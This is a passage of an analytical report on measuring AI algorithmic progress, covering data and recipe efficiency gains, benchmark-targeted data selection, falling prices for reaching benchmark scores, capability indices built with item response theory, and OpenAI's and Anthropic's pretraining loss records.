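Models that combine pictures and text provide a more encouraging example. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. CLIP does better in small training runs and MaMMUT in large ones, with the crossover between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP on each of several datasets. Because the gain from MaMMUT changes with scale in much the same way on each dataset, a developer could measure it on one and have a reasonable idea of what to expect on the others.

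### Seven years of recipes and datasets

Loss is a poor measure of how much better training data helps, so an experiment from September 2026 used benchmark scores instead. The researchers chose one published model recipe (the network's design, optimiser and settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small language models on combinations of the two. The earliest recipe came from GPT-2 and the latest from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model's score was its average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

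At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave an efficiency gain of 12.0, while switching recipes gave 3.7. At a slightly smaller compute budget, the sum of one number for the recipe and another for the dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so the paper concludes that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent.

If the efficiency gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiplied, the combined gain would be about 44-fold. Changing both at once gave only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. One possible reason is that the model with both improvements matches the old one at a much smaller budget than the model with only the new recipe does, and the new recipe may help less at that smaller budget.

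The researchers gave several reasons not to apply the 12-to-3.7 split to large models. A small model has little capacity, so filtering out poor text helps it a lot. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially if strict filtering would leave so little that training would have to repeat it many times. Many improvements to model recipes are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and they bring little or no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both effects would make data look more important in small runs than in large ones.

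The split also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The ten benchmarks mostly test ordinary English, so much of the Pile's variety was of little use. The order could easily have been different on a programming test. The ranking of recipes also changed with the measure. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's on the benchmarks but had a lower loss on educational web text.

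A 12-fold gain is also large compared with earlier results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. The creators of the best new dataset, however, claimed a tenfold gain. The newer dataset in the 2026 experiment may be that much better, or the smaller budget may have exaggerated its advantage.

### Data that suits the test

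A more basic reason to doubt that gains from data are general is that developers judge a dataset by the benchmark scores of models trained on it, so over time the data comes to resemble the tests. Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but scores far higher, and its training data contains much more mathematics, code and question-answering. On this view, Llama 2 may still be better at things no one tests, such as recalling old posts from obscure web forums. The argument is based on experience of training models, not on measurements, but other work has tested parts of it.

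The most direct test is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple paper that describes a method called BETR. BETR compares web pages with practice questions from chosen benchmarks, then uses a simple classifier to select the tenth of the text that most resembles them. The researchers trained more than 500 models, using about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP each, to measure the effect.

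Selecting text to suit ten standard benchmarks gave an average gain of 4.7 over unselected text. For one collection of web text, the gain ranged from 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The gain varied almost sixfold between tests even though the improvement, the model design and the method of measurement were the same throughout.

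Selecting training text for a single benchmark widened the differences. Models trained on text selected for MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, scored 53% on it. Models trained on text selected for Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored 26% on MMLU, about the score expected from random guessing on its four-option questions.

The results partly support the view that curating text for some skills weakens others. The selection that did best on the ten standard benchmarks came third on 39 others, averaging 44.2, against 46.4 for text selected to suit those 39 and 46.3 for an established general-purpose filter. That is a loss relative to other careful selections, but not necessarily relative to no selection. There were also outright losses. Selecting text to suit the 39 benchmarks raised the average on the standard ten from 63.3 to 65.0, but lowered the score on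 HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 60.5 to 58.3, so its efficiency gain on that test was less than 1.

Once there were more than about five targets, aiming at more of the 39 benchmarks generally improved scores on the standard ten, which played no part in the selection. Data gains can therefore be fairly general if the developer aims at many different skills. They also depend on scale, as one would expect from the 2026 experiment. The best policy was to keep about 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 30% at 10²³, so a strict filter that looks excellent in a small run could be a poor choice for a large one.

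### Knowledge and code

Even the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data depends on the skill. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained language models of many sizes at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they found the model sizes that gave the lowest loss on factual questions and on programming. Factual questions favoured larger models, while programming favoured smaller models trained on more data.

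The training text contained far more factual material than code, which might have caused the difference. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the proportions at the smallest budget. Raising the share of code favored larger models for programming, but at equal proportions of relevant text, factual knowledge still needed more parameters than programming did. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more room to store them.

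The Chinchilla correction shifted training towards smaller models and more data, so if knowledge favours larger models than code does, the correction should have improved programming more than factual recall. Roberts and colleagues did not measure either gain, and the two may not differ by much. The best model size varied by over 30% with the text used to measure loss at the smallest budget, but by a little over 10% at the largest three. Other research they cite also found that the penalty for choosing the wrong size shrinks as budgets grow.

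The change in proportions had a clearer effect. As the share of code increased, loss on a collection of code fell and loss on general web text rose. Whether the new mixture was an improvement depends on the text used to test it, so no single efficiency gain describes it. Architecture can also favour one skill over another. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that mixture-of-experts designs improve memorisation more than reasoning. The twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume for such designs may therefore be too high for some skills and too low for others.

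### Which gains look portable

Of the three kinds of improvement, better optimisers come closest to a general gain. They aren't specific to any task, and the best ones help in fields as different as medical imaging and translation, though often only after retuning. But their gains are small, and a factor of 1.4 that varies between 0.8 and 2.6 makes little difference to a total gain in the thousands.

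The improvements that contribute most to such totals are also the ones whose gains on other tasks are hardest to predict. Most of the estimated gain in language modelling comes from replacing the LSTM, an architecture that image classification did not use. Better data may raise effective compute tenfold on a science quiz but less than twofold on a test of pronouns. An estimate based mainly on these two improvements therefore applies much better to text and the skills that benchmarks cover than to AI in general.

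The evidence is most limited at large scale. AlgoPerf's workloads take at most about a day on a few chips, the experiment with yearly recipes and datasets stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the comparison in speech comes from one study. Several of these gains change with compute, at different rates on different tasks, so gains that are similar in small runs could differ widely in the largest ones, or the reverse. Testing this would require training old and new methods side by side on several tasks with large budgets, and developers have little reason to spend that much on methods they have already abandoned.

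## The falling price of reaching a benchmark score

Developers rarely train full-size models with methods they have abandoned, but they publish the prices of the models they sell. Researchers have used these prices to track how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, across many tasks and with the largest models in commercial use. However, prices do not directly measure training efficiency, and they can fall for reasons unrelated to better algorithms.

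### What a price contains

Companies charge for their models by the token, so the price of one answer is roughly

price = tokens × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × markup

The tokens include any step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and the markup is the price divided by the cost of the computing. Each of the four factors can change independently. Better chips reduce the cost per FLOP, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that puts this improvement at about 30% a year. A model that reasons at length may cost less per token than an older one and still cost more per answer.

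The markup is the hardest part to observe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that where many firms compete, the lowest price should be close to the cost of running the model, because anyone charging much more would lose customers. This may not always hold. DeepSeek is among the cheapest sellers of its own models, yet figures it published in 2025 implied a theoretical profit of more than five times its costs. Even a large markup does not distort the rate at which prices fall if it stays the same. If it shrinks, prices fall faster than costs.

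The formula does not include training compute. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the training budget, which wastes training compute but makes every answer cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold requires ten to a hundred times as much training compute. That trade would lower prices without improving training efficiency.

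Prices are more useful for comparing tasks, because several of these influences affect every task alike. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of solving a chess problem and a physics question by the same factor, and companies charge the same price per token for both. If the price of solving one kind of problem falls faster than another over the same period, the main reasons are likely how soon small, cheap models learned to solve it and how many tokens they need.

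### Thirteen-fold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, traced the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date, it used the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached a given score. Across the pooled benchmarks, the cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

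*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctorate-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

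Costs fell faster for mathematics than for games. They fell 39–43% a quarter for games, or 7- to 10-fold a year, and 50–52% a quarter for mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year. Compounded over three years, 39% a quarter is a fall of about 380-fold and 52% a quarter is a fall of about 6,700-fold. A forecaster who applied the pooled rate to both subjects would overstate progress in games and understate it in mathematics.

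The cost of reaching a score falls at a rate that depends even more on the score's age than on the subject. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it is falling 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall is a shrinking markup. If the rate slows steadily over those two years, a typical score becomes about 140 times cheaper to reach in its first 18 months, so the cost in the GPQA example fell unusually fast.

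The ageing effect also complicates the comparison between subjects. If the models in the study reached their mathematics scores more recently than their games scores, prices would fall faster in mathematics for that reason alone.

In a comment on the summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies run at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in price may be a growing subsidy. Another commenter argued that a benchmark score leaves out the retries, checking and human approval that real work requires, and expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

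### From 9-fold to 900-fold

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), found a much wider spread, with prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold per year depending on the benchmark and the score. The analysis used the price per token and did not count how many tokens each model needed.

Most of that spread comes from the choice of score and period. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. A line fitted through four models drops from $11.09 to $0.21 per million tokens in seven months, or almost 900-fold a year. The fitted price of matching the original GPT-4's lower score on the same exam fell 40-fold a year, even though both series end with the same cheap model, Microsoft's Phi 4. The slowest fall was 9-fold a year over 19 months, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU.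 Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

Differences between tasks are easier to see when the starting model is the same. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in 2023. For each of five tests, the table shows the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that matched GPT-4's score. It gives two yearly factors for the fall in price, one up to that model's date and one up to March 2025, when Epoch AI published the analysis.

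| Test | Cheapest match | Price per million tokens | Total fall | Yearly factor to the match | Yearly factor to March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 208 | 17 | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 313 | 27 | 18 |
| Hardest MATH problems | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 313 | 46 | 27 |
| Chatbot Arena, users' preferences | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 536 | 56 | 23 |
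| HumanEval, programming | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 375 | 78 | 19 |

(The MATH row starts from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the others from the March version.)

Up to the date of the cheapest match, programming appears to have improved more than four times as fast as academic knowledge. But the price of matching GPT-4 in programming then stayed at ten cents for the rest of the period. With those flat months included, the yearly factors range only from 14 to 27. The tasks still differ by a factor of about two a year, but this is far less than the gap between 9-fold and 900-fold. The estimate also depends on whether it uses actual prices or a fitted line. On GPQA Diamond, actual prices fell 27-fold a year up to Phi 4, while the fitted line fell 40-fold a year because it starts above GPT-4's real price and ends below Phi 4's.

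### Taking out hardware and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the fall that comes from better algorithms. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × performance + b₂ × time

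so that b₂ gives the change in cost at a fixed level of performance. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

On this measure, costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, was similar but much less certain because it was based on only 19 models. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that an earlier model had beaten, the estimated declines were smaller by almost a factor of two. They say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 figures because they counted tokens, left out the early years when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark.

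To remove the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many firms can sell the same one, and its price should stay near the cost of running it. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the price of using open-weight models fell about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli gives the estimate for GPQA Diamond as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

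The remaining threefold fall is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for training compute requirements, which halved every eight months, or fell about 2.8-fold a year. Tadepalli treats this as agreement between two measures of efficiency on fixed tasks, and gives the price-based estimate half the weight when combining it with three others. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the match is a coincidence, and that the price fell mainly because developers kept distilling larger and better models into small ones. In Byrnes's view, the small models improved because the larger models did, which can happen without any training method becoming more efficient.

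Byrnes offers this explanation without measuring it, but the adjustment does not rule it out, because removing the effects of hardware and competition leaves in the effects of distillation and of training small models for longer. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately count distillation and better data as algorithmic progress. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that developers could cut the cost of running a model threefold by using 3 to 9 times as much training compute. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so in principle that growth alone could account for a good part of the fall in price. The adjusted threefold fall is therefore good evidence that running a model of a given ability became much cheaper, but weak evidence of how much training efficiency improved.

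Even so, the study adds to the evidence that progress was uneven. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. All the scores come from the same exam, so the type of task can't explain the difference. Distillation might explain it, if developers put most of their effort into copying the strongest models cheaply. Mixture-of-experts designs might also contribute, since they seem to help more at higher scores.

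Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that higher spending per test was associated with about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, but with much less of the improvement in mathematics and programming. They suggest that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers, helped more on mathematics and programming and does not directly raise the cost of running a model.

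### How a price index treats new models

Government statisticians face a similar problem with computers, which get better as well as cheaper. A matched-model index compares each product's price with its own earlier price. If a phone costs $500 this year and $490 next year, the index falls by 2%. If the maker also introduces a much better phone at $500, the index does not fall further, because the new phone has no earlier price. A quality-adjusted index, also called a hedonic index, estimates how price depends on quality and uses that estimate to measure how much the price of a fixed quality has changed.

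Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built both kinds of index for AI models that developers rent over the internet. The study combines 21,024 listed prices with a capability index, a single score for each model that Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark results. For each period of 13 months, Zhu fitted

log(price) = a + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time, and β measures how much more a better model costs than a worse one sold in the same month.

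From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or 7%. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The average listed price of the models on sale actually rose by 0.07 a year. Over the same months, their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which at the going price of capability was worth 0.58 a year:

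0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51

All of the quality-adjusted fall came from better models appearing at similar prices, and a matched-model index misses nearly all of it. Half of the fall happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The quality-adjusted index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The first version of the study, from August 2026, gave larger falls of 0.73 for the quality-adjusted index and 0.10 for the matched-model index. Those figures included August, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live rather than archived web pages. The change of source made prices seem to drop, although the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August.

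The fall of 0.51 a year in Zhu's index is 1.7-fold, far less than Roodman's 13-fold. Zhu's index averages over everything on sale, whereas Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach each score. That explains only part of the difference, because Zhu also found that the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability fell just 1.6- or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The choice of models matters too. For 56 models whose usage in 2025 is known, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, or 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models. Differences in the period studied and the use of prices per token instead of per answer may account for some of the rest.

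Zhu also tried to calculate a price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it needs. Zhu has withdrawn the first version's result because the data do not establish it. One series now rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The series include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, too few to confirm or refute its 13-fold figure.

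### The same ranking with different distances

Zhu's capability index relies on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. On six of them, models with the same overall capability scored differently depending on the year they were released. Contamination, meaning that newer models had trained on the test questions, could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

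Zhu re-estimated capability without the six suspect benchmarks. The new ranking of 496 models was almost identical to the old one (correlation 0.998), but the estimated rate at which prices fell changed considerably. The table shows the result under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability score.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall with all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six |
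| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws from the range of likely scores | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking uncertain scores towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Using the best estimate as if it were exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The drop is 0.17 for the first treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, but the interval runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so the effect is not established. The drop is 0.40 for the second treatment and 0.51 for the third, both clearly different from zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. The random draws don't take price into account, which weakens the measured link between capability and price and hides some of the change.

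The estimated fall in price can depend on the capability scale even when the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose two old models cost $1 and $2 and score 0 and 1, while two new models at the same prices score 2 and 3. One extra point doubles the price, and the new models score two points higher at each price, so a fixed level of capability has become four times cheaper. Now suppose another scale gives the same four models scores of 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. The ranking and the two-point gain are unchanged, but it now takes 1.5 points to double the price, so the estimated fall is only 2^(2/1.5), or about 2.5-fold.

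Removing the six benchmarks from Zhu's data had much the same effect. The average gain in capability hardly changed, but the extra price for one standard deviation of capability fell by about half under the second and third treatments.

Efficiency gains can have the same weakness. In principle, measuring one requires only a ranking, because the gain is defined as how much more compute the old method needs to tie with the new one, and stretching the scale doesn't change which models tie. In practice, there is often no run of the old method that ties with the new one. Researchers then estimate how much capability rises with compute and use that to convert the new method's lead into a multiple of compute, which requires the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose a new method leads by one point at equal compute. If using ten times the compute adds one point, the efficiency gain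 is 10. If a different choice of benchmarks leaves the lead at one point but makes ten times the compute add two, the gain is only about 3.2, even if every model keeps its rank.

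## Pretraining loss and capability indices as measures of general progress

The measurements in vision, translation and games each tracked systems built for a single task. A current language model can translate, write programs, answer science questions and play chess, so combining gains from separate domains may seem unnecessary. A researcher could instead measure the model's general ability and estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach it. This would give a single efficiency gain without anyone having to decide how much each task should count.

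Testing whether efficiency gains in one domain add up to general effective compute requires a good measure of general ability, and researchers mostly use two. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The two give very different figures for the effective compute of OpenAI's models since 2023, which suggests that they don't measure the same general ability.

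### How an index turns results into a score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, so a right answer to a hard question is better evidence of high ability than a right answer to an easy one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a mathematics index of this kind, in which the probability that a model answers question j correctly is

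σ(aⱼ × (θ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the actual results. ECI applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap enough. An index can therefore compare models from 2022 and 2026, even though the tests that were hard for the older models are far too easy for the newer ones.

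The results don't determine the zero point or the unit of the ability scale. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every aⱼ is halved. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the difference in ability between those two models.

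The choice of curve is also an assumption. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 give the right answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. The formula treats the two gains as equal steps in ability. We could instead define ability as e^θ and change the curve to match. Every prediction would stay the same, but the three abilities would become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and steady progress would look like accelerating progress. The number of points models gain each year therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

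### What one dimension can hide

A single score is useful only if results on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and they do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that one dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation in publicly available language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks.

That is good evidence that one number can rank models fairly well, but much weaker evidence that efficiency gains are the same on every task. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for programming tenfold each year and the compute needed for pronoun questions twofold, while developers train every model with the same amount of compute. Scores on both tests would rise each year, and one dimension could explain nearly all the variation, even though one gain is five times the other. Detecting the difference would require models whose compute varies independently of their date, but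 newer models have usually used more compute.

Compute plays no part in calculating an index. To get from points to effective compute, a researcher has to add separate estimates of how much compute each model used and fit something like

score = constant + k × log₁₀(compute) + g × year

If ten times the compute adds k points and a year of better methods adds g points, efficiency improves by a factor of 10^(g/k) a year. As with Zhu's index, the result depends heavily on k.

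### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, prefers loss as a measure of general progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. If so, loss should track general progress without anyone having to choose a set of tasks. The post, from 22 November 2026, gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code.

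overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model assigned to the correct next token. It rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which means a typical probability of about one half.

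Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The speed-up is about four- to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

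This is surprising because a scaling law predicts a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so each lowers the loss by less than the last. If the measurements are right, the effective compute of OpenAI's pretraining must have grown much faster in 2026 than in the years before.

But the first of the two lines fits those earlier years poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. So the loss fell a lot early on, stayed roughly flat for a long stretch except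 for GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply.

### Delayed work or a real acceleration

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks mostly public information can explain the break, and faults METR's analysis for leaving this explanation out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had more chips available than its earlier models had used, and could increase the size of its training runs several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was enough time for this.

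gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It would make the steep slope a poor guide to the pace of research, because a model's date shows when OpenAI used an idea, not when someone had it. If the model at 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 onwards. That is about twice METR's slope for the years before the break and a quarter of its slope afterwards. Part of the fall would also come from physical compute instead of better methods. OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can separate the two.

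Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Some of the contrast may arise because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI would produce this pattern, whereas an industry-wide acceleration should have shown up more clearly at Anthropic too. However, the two companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

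### Problems with the test text

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but says it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the code sample is small. The small sample is probably less of a problem for comparing models than for drawing general conclusions. All 13 models predicted the same text, so an unusually hard file raises the loss for all of them. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent code in general, let alone other text.

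Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code overstates their general progress. Ivanov tested something close to this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measuring the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, each drawn from three datasets newer than any of the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture hardly affected Ivanov's main result. The correlation was sometimes weaker on individual datasets, which matters because OpenAI's sample comes from one codebase. Ivanov's models also had no special familiarity with the code they were tested on, whereas an OpenAI model trained on other parts of the company's codebase might do better on the held-out part without being better at anything else.

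Comparisons of loss between companies also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms of a model's probabilities add up to 900 over a file. If its tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. Another model with the same total but 1,200 tokens has a loss of 0.75, though both predict the whole file equally well. That gap of 0.15 is as large as the entire fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Dividing the total by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind.

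Changing tokenizers can also distort a single company's record. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer pieces, the loss of GPT-4o and later models would look too high next to GPT-4's, and some of the flat stretch would be due to the tokenizer change. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, which came long after the switch.

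A very capable model can have an infinite loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could do almost any job, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. This matters mainly if developers have a reason to make their loss look high, as they would under a rule limiting how low it could go. Larsen and colleagues also list difficulties that Pachocki concedes: loss is hard to compare between companies, it has no direct connection to tests of particular abilities, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value.

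### Higher scores at the same loss

Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains in post-training, and those gains have been large. Post-training covers the stages of training after pretraining, the most important of which is reinforcement learning.

In the clearest example, from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, has a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127, although their pretraining losses were about equal. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning in general brought large gains on measures such as ECI but almost no change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and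 the shift to reasoning models.

Ivanov estimated how much of the rise in ECI scores is not explained by loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted ECI as a linear function of the original model's loss and the finished reasoning model's release date. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scores 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) would remain even if loss did not improve.

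Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The sample is small, and fits that use only one developer's models can give rather different shares, though 52% stays within their error bars. Release date is also a proxy for everything besides loss that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training data closer to the benchmarks. Still, loss and date together predict scores well, but neither does alone.

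### Two accelerations at different times

The measures also differ on when progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, accelerated by 40% that October. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat at the time.

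OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, but neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index, a similar measure, shows a break at that point, according to Techkoll's summary of a 5 December METR note by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich. The three had expected a break because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

Rescaling an index can't remove this disagreement. If ability were a smooth function of loss alone, a sudden change in how fast one improves would appear in the other at the same time. A different smooth function could turn steady growth into gradual acceleration, as in the e^θ example, but it couldn't remove a sharp bend. So either something besides loss affects the scores, or the bend is partly noise in a short record.

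Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score higher than another with the same pretraining loss, and both indices let each model use as many tokens as works best for it. OpenAI's models may have relied on pretraining and on the use of extra tokens in different proportions at different times. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer this only as a possible explanation, in a note that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

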